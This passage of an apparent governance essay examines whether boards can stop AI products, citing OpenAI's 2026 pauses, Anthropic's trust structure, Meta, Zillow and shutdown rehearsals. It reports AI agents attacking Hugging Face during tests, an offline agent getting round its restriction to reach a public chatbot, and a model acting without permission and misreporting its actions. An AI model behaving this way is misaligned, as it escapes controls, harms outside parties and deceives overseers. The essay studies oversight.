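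Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay, and that its requests for more information had held up other models. He said nobody had pushed back. This is the best public evidence that OpenAI's directors can slow a release. But Kolter didn't name the models or say how long the delays lasted, and requests that met no resistance can't show what would happen if management refused.

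It is more doubtful whether the committee learns enough in time. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have dedicated staff. It also found no evidence of what the committee knew before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. That attack happened during testing, so the power to halt a release could not have prevented it. The broader right to approve safety and security actions might have covered the tests, but OpenAI hasn't published the contract or said how it interprets those words.

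The Foundation and the company also have nearly the same directors. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site, counts 11 on the Foundation's board, nine of whom also sit on the company's. The other two are Kolter, who still chairs the committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano joined its board and the committee in September 2026 and is a non-voting observer on the company's board. His appointment met a deadline the attorneys general had set, with about six weeks to spare.

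Christiano is an unlikely person to appoint as a formality, although critics call his appointment the bare minimum and, in numbers, it is. According to InfoCom, he wrote on joining that he saw a significant risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce it to an acceptable level. He can read a safety report without management interpreting it for him, which may help a committee with no known staff more than an extra vote would.

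Bonta can also enforce the terms from outside, and he sued OpenAI over its safety record in November 2026. OpenAI reportedly plans to list its shares in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain wants the company to confirm that the Foundation's powers and the committee's rights will remain in force after the listing. Board members would then face many more investors who had bought shares expecting growth.

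### Who decided on the pauses of 2026

OpenAI slowed or stopped its own work four times between August and September 2026. The public accounts attribute these decisions to managers or to the company.

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its coming model Astra had "critical" cyberattack abilities. Citing its own safety framework, the company said it would slow development until it had adequate safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

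On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. Altman said the company had always promised to act if its models' abilities advanced faster than its safety work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI wanted to be extremely confident it could measure what its models could do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that many other Astra tasks stayed on hold until staff had moved them to more secure systems, and that the largest training run did not restart until 28 August.

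In a further halt, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models after an incident on 20 September. An agent that was supposed to work offline got around the restriction and reached a public chatbot. The company's monitoring raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but staff took about another two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

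On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to sell from October. Its safety team had found that the model sometimes continued without asking permission and inaccurately reported what it had done. Saachi Jain, who leads the team, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", and OpenAI confirmed her verdict, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

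| Decision | Who explained it publicly | Known cost |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Astra (7 August) | The company | Part of a delay of some weeks |
| Pause some training for two weeks (announced 18 August) | Altman and Pachocki | Part of the same delay, with the largest run held until 28 August |
| Halt work on the most capable models (September) | The company | 11 days |
| Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra (28 September) | Saachi Jain | The planned October release |

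On the available evidence, management stopped the work, since none of these accounts mentions a vote by the board or the Safety and Security Committee. The committee may well have taken part, because it has the final say on whether OpenAI releases models such as Astra, according to InfoCom. OpenAI has also said that the committee would oversee the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. But having the power to stop the work doesn't show that the board or the committee did so, and Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by September.

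OpenAI hasn't said how much any of the four decisions cost it. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that Astra was late by "a certain number of weeks". When the model came out, only a small group got its most advanced cybersecurity features, although the company considers such sales a critical source of revenue. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra a day before its annual developer conference. Customers could still buy GPT-6 Astra and two other models that the company had added the week before, as Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports.

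### Proof of restraint, or restraint after the harm

One interpretation is that the pauses refute the claim that competition prevents any developer from stopping. OpenAI gave up weeks in a close race, though no law required it to. Toner, who has little reason to flatter the company's management, called the August pause a positive sign and told NPR in September that taking more time was a good decision.

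The staff may have helped. Several senior safety people had recently left, and Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom thinks more researchers would have left without the August pause. OpenAI's employees threatened to leave in 2023 because the board had disrupted the company's growth, but by 2026 some of them seemed more willing to leave because of that growth. A board that wants to slow down may therefore have more allies in the company than the events of 2023 suggest, particularly if it explains its reasons to them.

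The less flattering reading is that OpenAI stopped only after the damage was done. Not For Private Gain, drawing on the company's own report, points out that OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by its agents to a test on 27 June but advised that they did not need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. Staff fixed it and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began four days later. A one-week pause at the start of July would have cost less than the later pauses and might have prevented the attack.

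The pauses were also short, and OpenAI decided for itself when each could end. Toner told NPR that all the leading developers say they want to act responsibly, but doubted that the public could trust them to do so with "a competitor breathing down their neck" (WBOI, *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns*, 2026). Anthropic said in August that it did not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, Axios reported. That may have been right, but outsiders couldn't easily check it.

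The sceptical reading fits the August pause and the September halt, which each followed an incident, better than it fits the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's release tests worked as intended in that case, since they found faults before any customer had used the model and the company acted on them. The summer's incidents probably made it easier to shelve the model, because another failure would have been more damaging.

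Both readings leave out that OpenAI delayed future products while it kept selling its existing ones. It gave up revenue it hoped to earn, while the insurer's directors would give up $50 million a year that already pays for salaries and dividends. Management also made or announced the decisions, so they don't show that a board could have imposed them on an unwilling chief executive.

### Zillow closes its home-buying business

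The American property website Zillow shut down a business that was bringing in most of its revenue. Starting in 2018, Zillow bought houses directly from their owners, using algorithms to estimate what each would sell for, then renovated and resold them. In the third quarter of 2021, this business produced about $1.2 billion of the company's $1.7 billion in revenue.

Zillow had also paid more for many of the houses than it now expected to sell them for. It wrote down their value by $304 million for that quarter and warned of further losses. It had stopped making new offers in October, and on 2 November it announced that its board had decided to close the business. The company planned to cut about a quarter of its staff. Its chief executive and co-founder, Rich Barton, said house prices had proved far harder to forecast than the company had expected. Zillow's shares fell by about 25% the next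 day.

Zillow's case shows that a company can abandon its largest source of revenue within weeks, lay off thousands of people and survive. But Zillow had a profitable advertising business to fall back on, and the board did not have to overrule management, which agreed with it.

The circumstances also made it unusually easy to stop. The business was raising revenue but losing money, and Zillow itself bore the loss because it had overpaid homeowners. Clear evidence of the loss came within months, when houses sold for less than they had cost. If the algorithms had harmed sellers a little at a time while Zillow made a profit, the same board would have had much less reason to act and much less evidence that it should. The insurer's assistant is closer to that case.

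### What could override Anthropic's trust

Anthropic tries to give safety an advocate whom investors can't dismiss. A single special share, Class T, gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to elect and remove four of the seven directors. The Trust is meant to have five independent trustees with knowledge of areas such as AI safety and national security, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Neil Shah, who works in global health, chairs it.

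The trust doesn't run the company, so it can't order anyone to withdraw a model. If Dario Amodei, the chief executive, refused to withdraw one, the trustees would have to persuade the four directors they elect, or replace them. Those four could then outvote the other three and order the withdrawal, or dismiss him. On paper, this is a better way to stop a model than most companies have, but it would take time and might be too slow if the danger were sudden.

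The founders' 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters also comes from one special share, which they hold through a company called Founder LLC. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that a majority of the seven founders decides how to use it. Four founders can therefore outvote all other shareholders combined on these matters, and Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela would need two others to join them.

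On these votes alone, the founders would not control the trust's four seats. But thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust is weakest in a dispute like OpenAI's in 2023, when employees sided with management against the directors. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body, but not one designed for AI safety.

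There is a good case for the founders' power, because investors who wanted a withdrawn model back on sale couldn't vote them out. The founders have also pledged 80% of their equity to charity. At the opening price of $111.50, each founder's remaining 20% would be worth roughly $5 billion, so they would still have a lot to lose from a long pause, though probably not enough to change how they live.

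Once most of the founders have left and their special share no longer exists, Anthropic's directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard. Hostile investors would then need longer to take over the board. But the trust appears never to have publicly overruled the company's management, and nobody can be sure how the founders, staff and partners would respond if it did.

### When a founder holds the votes

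Meta's directors have the same legal right to stop a product as any Delaware board, but their decision is much less likely to last. Mark Zuckerberg is both chief executive and chair, and he held about 61% of the votes in 2025 because his shares carry ten votes each. If the board shut down a profitable chatbot against his wishes, he could replace the directors and bring it back.

Outside shareholders can't do much more. The Straits Times notes that for years before Meta settled the states' claims in August 2026, it resisted activists who tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings. Zuckerberg could have defeated a proposal even if every other shareholder had voted for it.

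Directors in this position still have some influence. They can insist on seeing the research, record their objections and ask for the chief executive's reasons in writing. They can also resign and say why, which would alarm regulators and investors. These steps work by making a decision embarrassing or legally dangerous for the founder, and would do little to stop a founder who was sure he was right.

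A board is freer to overrule a chief executive who doesn't control the shareholder vote. At Alphabet, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half of the votes, but neither has a majority alone. The board could overrule the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, unless both founders objected. If the founders disagreed, the other shareholders' votes would decide.

Founder control can also make stopping easier. Zuckerberg could give up billions in revenue without any risk that shareholders would vote him out, whereas the chief executive of an ordinary company might lose the job within a year. The public then depends on one person's judgement, which is the situation Toner warned about. But a more democratic vote among shareholders would not necessarily favour caution, because many investors bought the shares for the growth.

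### How a board can prepare to stop

Directors are in the strongest position if they settle the details of a shutdown before anyone has a reason to fight over them. The insurer's board could name the person who will switch off the assistant when it reaches a stopping condition, and confirm that this person doesn't need permission from the executive whose bonus depends on the assistant. OpenAI's board had to find two interim chief executives in three days, so the insurer's board could also decide in advance which executive would take over if its chief executive refused to cooperate or resigned.

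The board should also keep arguments about products separate from arguments about people where it can. An order to stop the system answering questions about flood cover leaves the chief executive in her job and lets her comply without losing face. If the directors have concluded, as OpenAI's did, that they can't trust what the chief executive tells them, they will have to deal with that directly. They should then have their evidence ready and be prepared to explain it to the staff on the first day.

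Investors and important partners are less likely to oppose a suspension they agreed to in advance. The insurer could tell its shareholders each year that it may suspend the assistant and roughly what this would cost. A six-month suspension would forgo about $25 million in profit, so the insurer could hold that much in reserve before committing the rest to dividends. A developer with long contracts for computing capacity would find this much harder. Before approving those contracts, its board should ask about the right to delay or resell the capacity.

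A rehearsal would show whether these arrangements work. If the insurer switched off the assistant for one weekend a year and sent every customer to staff, it would lose about $270,000 in profit. It might also find that no one on staff remembers how to quote for flood cover without the assistant, or that the off switch doesn't disable the version in the mobile app. The company could fix these problems in an ordinary month, but they would be much worse to discover on the day the board votes to stop the assistant.
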